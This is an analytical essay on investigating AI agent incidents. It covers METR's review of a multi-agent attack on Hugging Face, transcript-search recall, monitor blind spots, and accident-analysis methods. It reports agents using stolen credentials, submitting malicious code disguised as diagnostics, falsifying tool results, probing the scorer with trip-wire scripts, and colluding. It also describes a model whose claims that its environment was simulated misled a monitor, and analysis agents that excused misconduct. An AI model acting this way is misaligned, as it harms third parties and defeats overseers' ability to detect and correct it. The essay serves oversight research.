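METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. The published report doesn't give their average length, but if we assume five million tokens each, they came to 6.5 billion tokens. At fifty hours per million tokens, one person would need 325,000 hours, or about 160 working years, to read them once. By its last visit, METR could send a model up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass would take about 16 minutes and twelve passes a little over three hours. The investigators had to delegate the reading, so the useful questions are how to organise it and how to find the model's mistakes.

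A large search usually has three stages:

1. Ordinary code searches every record for something cheap to detect, such as a web address, and discards the records that don't contain it.
2. A model reads the remaining records, flags passages and gives its reasons.
3. People read the flagged passages and, ideally, a random sample of the rest.

A case that one stage drops never reaches the next, so the losses multiply. If the filter keeps 90% of the real cases, the model flags 80% of those, and people recognise 95% of what the model flags, the investigation finds 68% of them:

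0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

The filter also needs something to search for. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent System Operations* that conventional methods for detecting anomalies in logs are inadequate for failures specific to agents. For example, a filter for error messages would have discarded the wholesaler's run because it produced none.

### METR's analysis agents

METR's analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed large trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reports often were hard to understand or failed to highlight the most important findings. People can't check every statement in them against billions of tokens, and METR says it had to defer substantially to the agents.

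The public version of the model was not suited to the job because its safeguards against hacking interfered with analyzing hacking transcripts. OpenAI let METR use the model without those safeguards. An investigator without the developer's cooperation might be unable to continue at this point.

Some of the mistakes were simple. While preparing an early figure, one analysis agent missed a lot of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. When METR asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims didn't hold up.

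GPT-5.6 Sol helped build a database of messages from the transcripts. The database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but the message board held only a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks much of the excess consisted of messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Mistaking attempts for completed actions in this way would add events that never happened to a timeline.

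The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like a routine diagnostic test. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second, reviewing the case, said the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, because the message board had approved the submission and the agent might have thought the repository's owner had too. The board's approval did not excuse the submission, because the board's members were carrying out the attack.

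METR worries that such summaries made the agents' reasoning look too innocent and their coordination too impressive. This matters most for findings about motive, such as the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans. That conclusion depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception, which it failed to describe plainly in at least one case. The date the attackers lost access to Hugging Face is much more reliable, because Hugging Face separately reported the same date.

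GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it and had cooperated in activity they knew was out of scope. METR could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis, and suspected that reading about agents colluding might make it more likely to collude. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. Carelessness and a habit of accepting the agent's account are enough to explain the mistakes they describe.

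METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both judgements seem right. If so, the investigators accepted a less reliable account because they could not have produced one in that time without AI.

### Anthropic's missed incident

Anthropic found its first three break-ins in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and a scan of them revealed the fourth incident. The original search seems to have failed because it left out relevant transcripts,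 not because the agent misjudged the ones it read. Improving the model's judgement can't fix that, but an independent list of every test run might.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking, training runs and logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity. At METR's price of $300 per transcript, reviewing all 481 million would have cost more than $140 billion. Most were presumably much shorter, but the comparison shows why a search this large starts with a cheap filter.

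Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test, though a small one. The share of real cases that a search finds is its *recall*. A search with a recall of only 50% would still find all four about 6% of the time:

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

The four cases were also very alike, since all came from misconfigured hacking tests built by the same company. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. The result is therefore decent evidence that no similar break-in remains hidden, but weak evidence about other kinds of harm, especially harm that doesn't involve the internet.

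### Readers misled by the agent's reasoning

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether the monitor that checks its transcripts after a run would have caught them. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript first, and a second filter reviews what it flags. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident where that model published a malicious software package. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor had treated this as true.

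Keeping the reasoning in the transcript sometimes helps. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model's break-in, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it was doing. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls, results or user messages. An investigator should therefore have the reviewing model read each important transcript twice, once with the chain of thought and once without it, and look closely at the passages where the two readings differ. This roughly doubles the cost, so it may be practical only for transcripts that a first search has picked out.

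GPT-5.6 Sol accepted an agent's excuses in a similar way, so the problem isn't confined to one company's models. It also affects the graders Anthropic designed for its experiments on the incidents. Anthropic read through outputs the graders flagged but could not check all of their results by hand. It trusts comparisons between two conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too lenient in both can still detect a difference between them. This is sensible if the grader is equally lenient in both, but the monitor's results show that it may not be, since the same actions looked harmless or suspicious depending on whether the agent's explanation accompanied them.

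### Tests of automated diagnosis

Finding a suspicious passage is easier than explaining a failure. Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) is an early test of whether a model can explain one. The model receives the record of a failed run by several agents and must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the test set.

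Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, labelled the critical step and type of failure in 170 failed runs from 11 settings. They also built a program that generates constraints for a run, checks each step against them, and records every violation with its evidence. A model then uses this record to choose the critical step. On average, this method was 75% better at locating the critical step than earlier work. The record of violations may be more useful to an investigator than the model's answer, because a person can check each entry separately. The ICML version of the abstract gives 115 failed runs, so anyone comparing results should check which set they come from.

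The records in these tests are far smaller than those of a real incident. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, therefore assembled 50 failures with much longer logs and ran newer models on these and on four older test sets. After the model's first answer, their program prompted it three more times to challenge its conclusion and look for evidence it hadn't yet examined. The scores below run from 0 to 1, but each test set has its own scoring method, so they are comparable only within a row.

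| Test set | Failed runs | Median length in tokens | What the model has to identify | GPT-5.5, first and last answer | Claude Opus 4.8, first and last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (one part) | 126 | 2,400 | Responsible agent and decisive step | 0.516, 0.437 | 0.373, 0.349 |
| Barke and colleagues (retail tasks) | 29 | 7,200 | Critical step | 0.310, 0.241 | 0.414, 0.379 |
| TELBench | 33 | 39,000 | Earliest harmful passage | 0.182, 0.242 | 0.091, 0.152 |
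| TRAIL | 148 | 100,000 | Location and type of each error | 0.143, 0.207 | 0.133, 0.152 |
| Raj and colleagues | 50 | 286,000 | Type of the first consequential error | 0.356, 0.569 | 0.471, 0.608 |

Further searching improved results on the long logs but worsened them on the short ones, where the model had already read nearly everything and the extra prompts mostly pushed it to change its answer. Some of these differences are very small. On the 33 runs of TELBench, each model got two more answers right, and on the 29 retail tasks GPT-5.5 got two fewer.

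The gain on the longest logs is larger but harder to interpret. As a control, Raj and colleagues asked the models to reconsider without telling them to look for new evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached only 0.479, which suggests that the new evidence mattered. GPT-5.5 reached 0.569 either way, so asking that model to think again was enough. In the longest third of the logs, further searching didn't improve Opus 4.8's score. Those logs were shorter than many of the July transcripts, and the method has not yet been shown to work at that length.

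A model with access to a complete log may also read only a small part of it. On TRAIL, Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 tokens of distinct text by its first answer and 24,000 by its last, while the median log contains 100,000 tokens. Part of the gap arises because logs contain a lot of repeated text. Even so, an investigator who reports that a model "reviewed" a transcript should state how much of it the model opened.

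First readings were especially unreliable for detecting faults in the test itself, such as a grader that contradicted the instructions. Opus 4.8 found only 5% of these faults in its first pass over the 50 long logs. One more round of searching raised this to 50% without adding any false alarms. A program built for this purpose found 83%, but only about half of the faults it flagged were real. In July, many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and a model reading their transcripts only once might have attributed the problem to the agents and missed the faults in the tasks.

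A model can score low even when it understood what happened. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that some failed runs contain several plausible points of failure. When GPT-5.1 disagreed with the human label, it often chose a later step in the same chain of errors, such as submitting the wrong answer. GPT-5.1 was also no more consistent than an older model at finding the labelled step. ReplayRCA partly avoids this problem by testing whether a proposed correction works instead of comparing it with a label.

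AI systems can also give a correct answer with a bad explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that diagnose faults in microservices, the many small programs that together run a large website. This work resembles investigating an AI agent's failure, because the investigator starts with a symptom and searches logs for its source. The paper cites a result from another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, in which 76.0% of agents identified a correct service as the source but only 61.5% followed a verified path from it to the symptom. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 14.5% of those runs reached the right answer without a sound account of how the fault spread.

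Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 runs and compared the path each agent described with one that people had checked. The best combination of model and scaffold named the right service in 90.0% of cases. In those cases, its list of affected services scored 0.82 out of 1, but the links it drew between services, which correspond to the arrows in a STEP chart, scored only 0.67.

Two of the researchers then examined 154 wrong diagnoses, 50 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 by a Qwen model. In 54% of Sonnet's wrong diagnoses and 68% of Qwen's, the agent had never tested the link it claimed between two services. In 30% and 44%, it had treated missing data as a sign of health. Much less often, in 4% and 9%, it had failed to check that the supposed cause came before the symptom. Sonnet's wrong diagnoses took an average of 38 rounds of searching and its right ones about 31, so longer investigations weren't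 more reliable. A prototype that targeted these mistakes raised the share of correct answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the system, which suggests that at least some of these mistakes can be prevented.

### Checks to publish with the findings

The most direct check is to plant known cases among the records and count how many the search finds. Four planted cases are too few, as Anthropic's search shows. If a search finds all of 29 planted cases, its recall for cases of that kind is probably above 90%, because a search with a recall of exactly 90% would find all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). Some of the agents in the planted cases should give an innocent explanation for what they do, since such explanations misled the monitor. Whoever writes the search prompt shouldn't know what the planted cases look like. METR had something like this test by accident, when its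 sweep for tampering missed the falsification by PHASEONE10841.

Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones, so a report should also estimate how many real cases the search missed. Two separate searches make this possible, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one sweep finds 40 genuine cases of tampering and another finds 30, of which 24 are also among the first 40. The first sweep therefore caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all cases, the total is about 50:

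40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together, the two sweeps found 46 different cases, and both missed an estimated four more. That estimate is too low if the sweeps tend to miss the same cases, which would happen if the same innocent-looking description misled both.

The second search should therefore use a model from another developer, preferably one that wasn't involved in the incident. A different model may still share some blind spots, but it should be less likely to protect the agents under investigation. When the models disagree, people should review the case rather than let the models vote, because a vote can discard a correct finding that only one model made. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues combined the answers of four models from three developers and got a score of 0.431 for identifying types of error, whereas Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.482.

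Confidentiality may prevent a company from using a competitor's model to read its records. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim passages of chain of thought, and it would probably refuse to send whole transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid this problem, though the model might read them less well.

People also need to read a random sample of what the model flagged and another of what it didn't. The first sample shows how many flags are false alarms, which can be common even in a short list, as in METR's search for agents that considered alerting a human. The second shows whether the search misses frequent events, but it can't rule out rare ones. Suppose people read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first filter discarded and found no incidents. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be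 as high as about one in a thousand (3 / 3,000), or some 470,000 incidents. For events that rare, planted cases test the filter better.

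## Which works better, a timeline or a thematic analysis?

For a single incident, a timeline is the better place to start, because it helps explain how the incident happened and shows what each person and agent could have known when they acted. A thematic analysis groups evidence by pattern instead of by time, which shows what many runs had in common. It is better for finding out whether a behaviour, such as using stolen credentials, occurred and how common it was. Safety research gives some support for using both methods, but no published study seems to have compared them.

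### The case for a timeline

A timeline shows which options were still open at each moment. For example, the wholesaler's employee could still have prevented the deletion at 14:09, but not at 14:11. A timeline also shows gaps, such as the six minutes in which nobody looked up what "T-" meant. A thematic analysis usually loses this information, because filing a passage under "scope missing" separates it from what happened before and after.

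Dekker's warning about gathering clues from different times and places is the most serious objection to themes. Suppose the wholesaler's investigator searches a month of company messages and finds four warnings, each sent to a different person and none to the employee who clicked "approve". An engineer wrote that the agent misreads codes, a salesperson mentioned that "T-" accounts were trade customers, an automatic alert reported a failed backup, and someone in another department complained that the approval screen showed too little information. Grouping these messages under the heading "ignored warnings" would suggest that the company knew enough to prevent the deletion and did nothing, even though nobody had seen all four together.

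The fact that the warnings were scattered is also a finding, because a better-run company would have collected them, but it is a different finding with a different remedy. The investigator can only tell the two findings apart by checking who received each message and when, which means putting the messages back on a timeline.

### The case for themes

A timeline's main weakness is that it draws attention to the last person who could have prevented the harm. One example is the derailment at Grayrigg in England, which Underwood and Waterson (2013) describe in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*. On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. One passenger died. The bars that held the movable rails in position had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a local manager who had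 volunteered to combine two inspections forgot to check the points. Nobody at the next day's review meeting noticed the omission, and the maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

The forgotten inspection stands out on a timeline because it should have revealed the damage. But Britain's rail accident investigators also found conditions that had lasted for years and have no obvious place among the events of February 2007. A 2005 policy change had restricted access to the track. Network Rail, which runs the railway's infrastructure, had no clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners on the bars, and it had underestimated the risks of this design of points.

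An investigator can partly correct this by starting the timeline earlier. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, criticise common methods for going back only a few steps before the failure. By contrast, the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia went back about 22 years, to the first shuttle launch.

Even a very long timeline of one derailment can't show whether managers elsewhere were also missing inspections. Investigators would have to compare inspection records from many places. If one in ten inspections were missing, reminding one manager to be more careful would achieve very little. Similarly, a timeline of one run shows an agent struggling with an impossible task, but investigators have to compare many runs to see that the test was faulty.

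### AcciMap and STAMP

A third option is to arrange causes by who could have controlled them. The *AcciMap*, which Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, charts causes on six levels, from bottom to top: the equipment and physical work, the staff, their managers, the company, regulators and trade associations, and the government. Arrows show how a decision on one level affected another. An AcciMap of Grayrigg would put the broken bars on the bottom level, the forgotten inspection on the staff level, and the missing standard for fasteners on the company level. With this layout, the inspection no longer looks like the main cause just because it came late.

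*STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation or machine places limits, called *safety constraints*, on the level below and gets information back. To enforce a constraint, a person or program needs a reasonably accurate *process model*, which is their idea of what is going on. In *CAST*, the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident, the investigator looks for a constraint that failed and asks why nobody enforced it.

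The wholesaler's agent was not allowed to delete live accounts. The employee could enforce this constraint by refusing a bad request, but the uninformative approval screen could easily have given them a wrong process model, so that they believed the agent was about to delete only test records. A timeline can record the employee's approval without prompting anyone to ask what the employee should have been able to see.

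Both methods need evidence about decisions made far from the accident, which is often hard to get. An AcciMap of the July attack would put the impossible tasks and the shared software store at the bottom, the on-call staff's advice of 27 June on the next level, and the approval to restart the tests on 7 July above that. METR could add little to those upper levels because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed. Although the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, it was investigating its own decisions.

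These methods also take practice. In *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, Underwood (2013) had six trainee investigators use STAMP on evidence from a simulated accident. STAMP didn't meet their needs for ease of use or clear diagrams. Underwood concluded that methods like this should be one part of an investigator's toolkit, because they may not suit every accident.

### What the comparative studies found

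Underwood and Waterson analysed Grayrigg with AcciMap, STAMP and the ATSB's model, which sorts factors into five levels from individual actions up to the organisation. The ATSB's model is based on the *Swiss Cheese Model*, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. Critics consider the Swiss Cheese Model too simple, but all three methods led the analysts to examine the system as a whole. The ATSB's model and AcciMap presented the findings more compactly, while STAMP followed systems theory more closely. According to Underwood's thesis, Underwood did the analyses and Waterson repeated only one, so it is hard to separate the effects of the methods from those of the person using them.

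*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter) compares AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS by applying each to the drowning of six students and their teacher in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. HFACS, with its fixed categories, is the closest of the three to a thematic analysis. The results differed significantly, but separate analysts used each method, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts. The study recommends using AcciMap with a standard list of failure types for the industry concerned. This would add themes to the map, which seems sensible because it would make accidents easier to compare.

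The European Commission's research centre ran a larger exercise, described in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021). Eleven teams of volunteers set out to analyse industrial accidents, mostly chemical ones, and six finished. Each team chose its own accident, so the exercise can't show whether different teams would reach the same conclusions about the same accident. Most teams applied several methods to their accident, establishing the chronology first, then the direct causes, then the underlying ones.

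One team analysed the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England with four methods. It reported that STEP, the timeline chart with a row for each actor, took days and covered the lowest four of the six levels, while the AcciMap took weeks and covered all six. Teams found STEP easy to learn and good at revealing missing information, but said it needed a second method to explain why each event happened. These were the teams' own opinions, and they also rated whether other analysts would get the same results without testing this.

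Allford and Wood also observe that an investigator's model determines in advance what the investigation has to reveal. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel made the same point in 2009 after studying Swedish investigation manuals, summing it up as "what you look for is what you find". In the benchmarking exercise, for example, a team that applied CAST to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant came up with many questions that the published report didn't answer. The team thought that Shell's safety culture had probably contributed, but could only speculate about how. Benner's reworking of the BP Amoco report supports the same point, though it is equally thin evidence.

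Timelines and thematic analyses can both miss what the investigator didn't think to look for. An investigator who doesn't give the manager a row in the timeline won't find the manager's decisions, and a classifier sweep for deception may miss falsified tool results if nobody thought to include them. Using two methods helps only if they lead the investigator to look at different things.

### Whether analysts agree with each other

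Inconsistent results limit the usefulness of AcciMap and STAMP. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a study in which thirty safety professionals analysed the Tempe crash. They spent an hour on each of three methods (AcciMap, the STAMP-based CAST, and a newer one called AcciNet) and repeated the work four weeks later. Their agreement with their own earlier results was only weak to moderate. Agreement between different analysts, measured for ten of them, was also weak to moderate, although CAST did significantly better than the other two methods on this measure.

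A real investigation is harder in one respect, because investigators normally have to find the contributory factors first. The researchers gave the participants a list of factors, 37 for AcciMap, and asked them only to place the factors on the right levels and connect them. But investigators have more than an hour, and the participants had only just learned the methods.

Smaller studies cited in the same paper also found disagreement. In four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, the causes identified overlapped by 65% when analysts used CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap. In a healthcare study, three teams using AcciMap drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes. They agreed more about front-line staff and physical processes than about the organisation. If this is typical, AcciMap is least dependable at the organisational levels, which investigators adopt it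 to examine.

Analysts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared participants' results with those of experts and again found only a weak to moderate match. A review of published analyses, *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), found that even methods designed to examine whole organisations produced more factors at the level of equipment and staff than at higher levels. Perhaps more goes wrong at the lower levels, but it may just be easier to get evidence about a broken part than about a board meeting.

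None of these studies measures how closely two investigators' timelines would agree. The July attack offers a little evidence, because OpenAI's and METR's times for its main steps differed by minutes. The two accounts agreed much less about the agents' goals. This is a fairly weak argument for using timelines as a shared starting point, because the time of an action is easier to agree on than its meaning, and the accounts weren't fully independent.

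No trial has had some investigators build timelines and others build themes from the same evidence, then compared how many failures each group's recommendations prevent. Such a trial would take years and a great many crashes if it studied train crashes, but it could take weeks with agents. Researchers could give both groups the same failed runs, apply each group's proposed correction, and replay the runs to see how often the agent then succeeds. ReplayRCA already scores AI diagnoses this way. The trial would mostly test corrections to an agent, its tools and its instructions, and would reveal much less about advice to change how a company is managed.

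### The two methods on the July attack

METR used both methods on the July attack, so we can compare what each contributed. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack. The timeline shows that this share depended heavily on when it was measured. It was about 20% before the agent 38148c extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took off, more than 90% soon joined. A reader who saw only the 58% figure might conclude that a little over half of such agents are willing to attack an outside company.

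The order of events also suggests why more agents joined the attack. After instructions for repeating the trick were on the board, an agent called MARB051 abandoned another project, raised the alarm and created a place there to organise the attack. Participation climbed steeply from about 06:00, and hundreds more agents switched to the attack around noon. News of a working method seems to have changed what the agents did, though the timeline alone can't prove this. OpenAI also launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, which may have contributed to the increase.

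The handover between the first organiser and its successor would also be easy to miss in a count, because the notes that PHASEONE10841 left for the new agent were among at least 5,161 files that agents shared that week. A timeline that includes the notes shows how the successor could start assigning work so quickly. For example, it learned from them that the source code of one component had already been inspected, so it didn't repeat that work.

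The timeline also connects the agents' attempts to find out how the scorer worked. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't watch the scoring. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script, a *trip-wire*, that would send a message to the board when something read the file containing the flag. Several agents near the end of their runs tried this. After some false alarms, a few trip-wires sent messages that the scorer had clearly triggered, which proved that the idea could work. But the messages usually showed only that something had read the flag, and the agents lost interest. The successor then read their reports, revived the project and assigned others to recruit volunteers. Early on 11 July, one volunteer's trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. 49903 deleted its own trip-wire minutes before submitting, so it never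 tried it on the scorer. A text search for trip-wire messages returned 351 matches, most of them probably false positives, and that total doesn't show any of this history.

The sweeps were better at finding out what agents didn't do, such as alerting a human. A timeline would show only an empty cell, which could equally mean that nobody had looked. METR's sweep for manipulation of the chain of thought found none, but found many agents reasoning that they must avoid seeing the calculated flag for their own task, for fear of being disqualified. An investigator listing events would have had no particular reason to record that avoidance.

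### Where each method corrected the other

An investigator working from a timeline of messages alone would probably conclude that the first agent to invent false tool results was the one that explained the method on the board on 9 July. The search of all transcripts turned up apparent earlier cases, and the timestamps suggested why one of them didn't spread. The transcript of the agent in that case ends about 22 seconds after its success, so it probably disabled its own run before it could tell anyone. The timeline also helped to check the search, by exposing the implausibly early case that METR treats as an error.

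Themes can also separate facts that belong together. METR presents the veto of the email to a dataset's owner as an example of ethical restraint. The agent that had asked for permission noted that the veto came from "38148C", apparently the same 38148c whose malicious dataset opened the way into Hugging Face's servers. METR discusses the veto and the attack in different places and doesn't mention the connection. On a chart with a row for each agent, a reader would see that the agent that objected to an unwanted email was also willing to break into servers. The report doesn't say when the veto happened, so it is unclear which came first.

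A timeline can also make a coincidence look like influence. At 21:13 on 9 July, an agent created the first known personal mailbox on the board, a folder where others could leave it messages. Another agent created one about five hours later. The second agent wrote in its reasoning that it might be introducing a new convention, and METR believes it had the idea independently. The earliest clear case of copying that the sweep found was about eight hours after that.

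This comparison can't show which method would have done better alone, because the same investigators used both, relied on the same AI model to read the transcripts, and had only six days. METR also used labels from the sweeps to help construct its timeline of the attack. If the model overlooked an important event, both methods could miss it. The results are still a good argument for combining the two.

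### Choosing a method and combining them

In *Accident Analysis Models and Methods*, a guide for safety professionals, Underwood and Waterson (2013) suggest choosing a method by the kind of system that failed. Methods based on a sequence of events are often enough when the system is simple and the failure stays in one part of it. Methods such as STAMP suit systems that are hard to describe fully and whose parts strongly affect one another. Signs of such a system include an accident of an unfamiliar kind, a long struggle to bring it under control, and consequences in several places. The wholesaler's deletion affected one database in one afternoon. The July attack took a form that OpenAI's responders did not anticipate, lasted for days and involved several companies.

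The type of system is only part of the choice, because an investigator usually has several questions about one incident:

| The investigator's question | Method |
|---|---|
| What could this person or agent have known when it acted? | Timeline |
| Who did something first, and who could have learned it from them? | Timeline, with messages traced from writer to reader |
| How common was a behaviour, and did it happen at all? | Thematic analysis of every run |
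| Which lasting conditions made the incident possible, and who could have changed them? | AcciMap or STAMP |
| Would the failure still have happened without this step? | Replay |

For one serious incident, the following order makes sense:

1. Build a short timeline, using records that the agents couldn't change wherever possible, and mark the gaps. One team in the European exercise recommended a "lighter" STEP chart for this stage, with an AcciMap to follow.
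2. Search every run for the behaviours that appear on the timeline, and for some that don't, such as attempts to warn somebody.
3. Put the most important passages from each theme back on the timeline, with their actors. If a theme combines facts that nobody could have known together, split it or drop it.
4. Map the lasting conditions by level, and ask who could have changed each one.
5. Replay the few steps that still look like causes, if the model and its surroundings are available.

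Investigators who have hundreds of minor failures instead of one serious incident should start with a thematic analysis. They can then use the themes to choose a few typical cases, and a few that fit no theme, for full timelines.

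## Who gets the records, and what must a report contain?

Investigators need records to build timelines, identify themes and run replays, and those records usually belong to the company whose agent caused the harm. The company decides who may see them, for how long, and how much those people may publish. These decisions determine which rows of the chart an outside investigator can fill in.

### METR's agreement with OpenAI

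On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. In what order did the agents take their key actions?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
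7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The first six closely follow a framework for outside investigations that METR had published the day before. According to The Decoder, the framework also covers whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that answering every question could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower investigation.

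None of the seven questions covers what OpenAI's staff knew or did. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it included the day on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. But the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR could not have filled in the staff's rows under these terms, even with every transcript.

OpenAI first offered METR two days on its premises and later invited it back twice, for six days in total. METR interviewed nine researchers in some depth. It could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it had no access to the main model.

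METR was free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of the transcripts' length, part of the main organiser's name, and some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

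### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics say METR's investigation was not independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions and could edit the result. It also controls whether METR can investigate the next incident, which gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. METR's investigators acknowledge in their report that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied the API credits for the analysis.

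METR considers the investigation "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let METR's analysis run ten times faster by the last visit than on the first, and brought outsiders in while its own staff were still working out what had happened. The best evidence for METR's view is that OpenAI provided a much fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out in its drafts that the first set was incomplete. METR also published conclusions about the agents' motives and the falsified transcripts that are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, so it is unlikely that METR was just repeating what the company said.

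The critics are still right about the terms. METR seems to have exercised independent judgement within limits that OpenAI could set and enforce. The most serious limits concerned the questions, and more data could not fix those limits. A precedent can also lower expectations, because the next company could present six days and seven questions as normal.

### Terms agreed since August

In September, Anthropic announced a METR investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents. The terms, set out in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), are broader than OpenAI's. METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

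METR does not appear to have published the results. Its list of updates on 23 November contained no report on these incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report from August. If the work began when Anthropic announced it, the first eight weeks ended in early November, so METR may have needed an extension.

METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the right to redact can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later, and Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the removal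 and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Both documents assess risks rather than incidents, but a company could redact an incident report in the same way.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask one of them, Apollo Research, to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. This limit on using employees' statements protects readers from careless remarks, but it could damage an incident investigation, because the reason for a decision like the one on 27 June may exist only in somebody's memory.

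More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for outside evaluation of serious incidents as well as models. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their access and terms. METR disclosed its access and terms for its investigation at OpenAI but did not have full editorial control.

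### What a transport accident board can do

An aviation accident board can investigate without being invited. Annex 13, the aviation rules that also set the order of a final report, gives the investigator in charge unrestricted control over the wreckage and access to all relevant material, including the flight recorders. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas. A board with similar powers over AI companies could have copied OpenAI's transcripts, network logs and staff messages on the first day. But METR waited more than two weeks after its first visit for the set of transcripts that revealed the most important organiser.

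Boards still rely on the companies they investigate, as the NTSB relied on Uber to play back the sensor data from Tempe. The NTSB manages this reliance by making companies *parties* to an investigation. A manufacturer or operator sends technical staff to help establish the facts, and may propose findings, but it doesn't write the analysis. The NTSB bars lawyers and insurers from this role and forbids parties to release information about the investigation without its approval. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published details of the crash.

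Under this model, OpenAI's engineers would have explained their systems without editing the report. Hugging Face could also have been a party, and the two companies could have compared their logs in person. That comparison might have settled whether the intruders first ran code on the outside sandbox at 04:01 or at 08:30.

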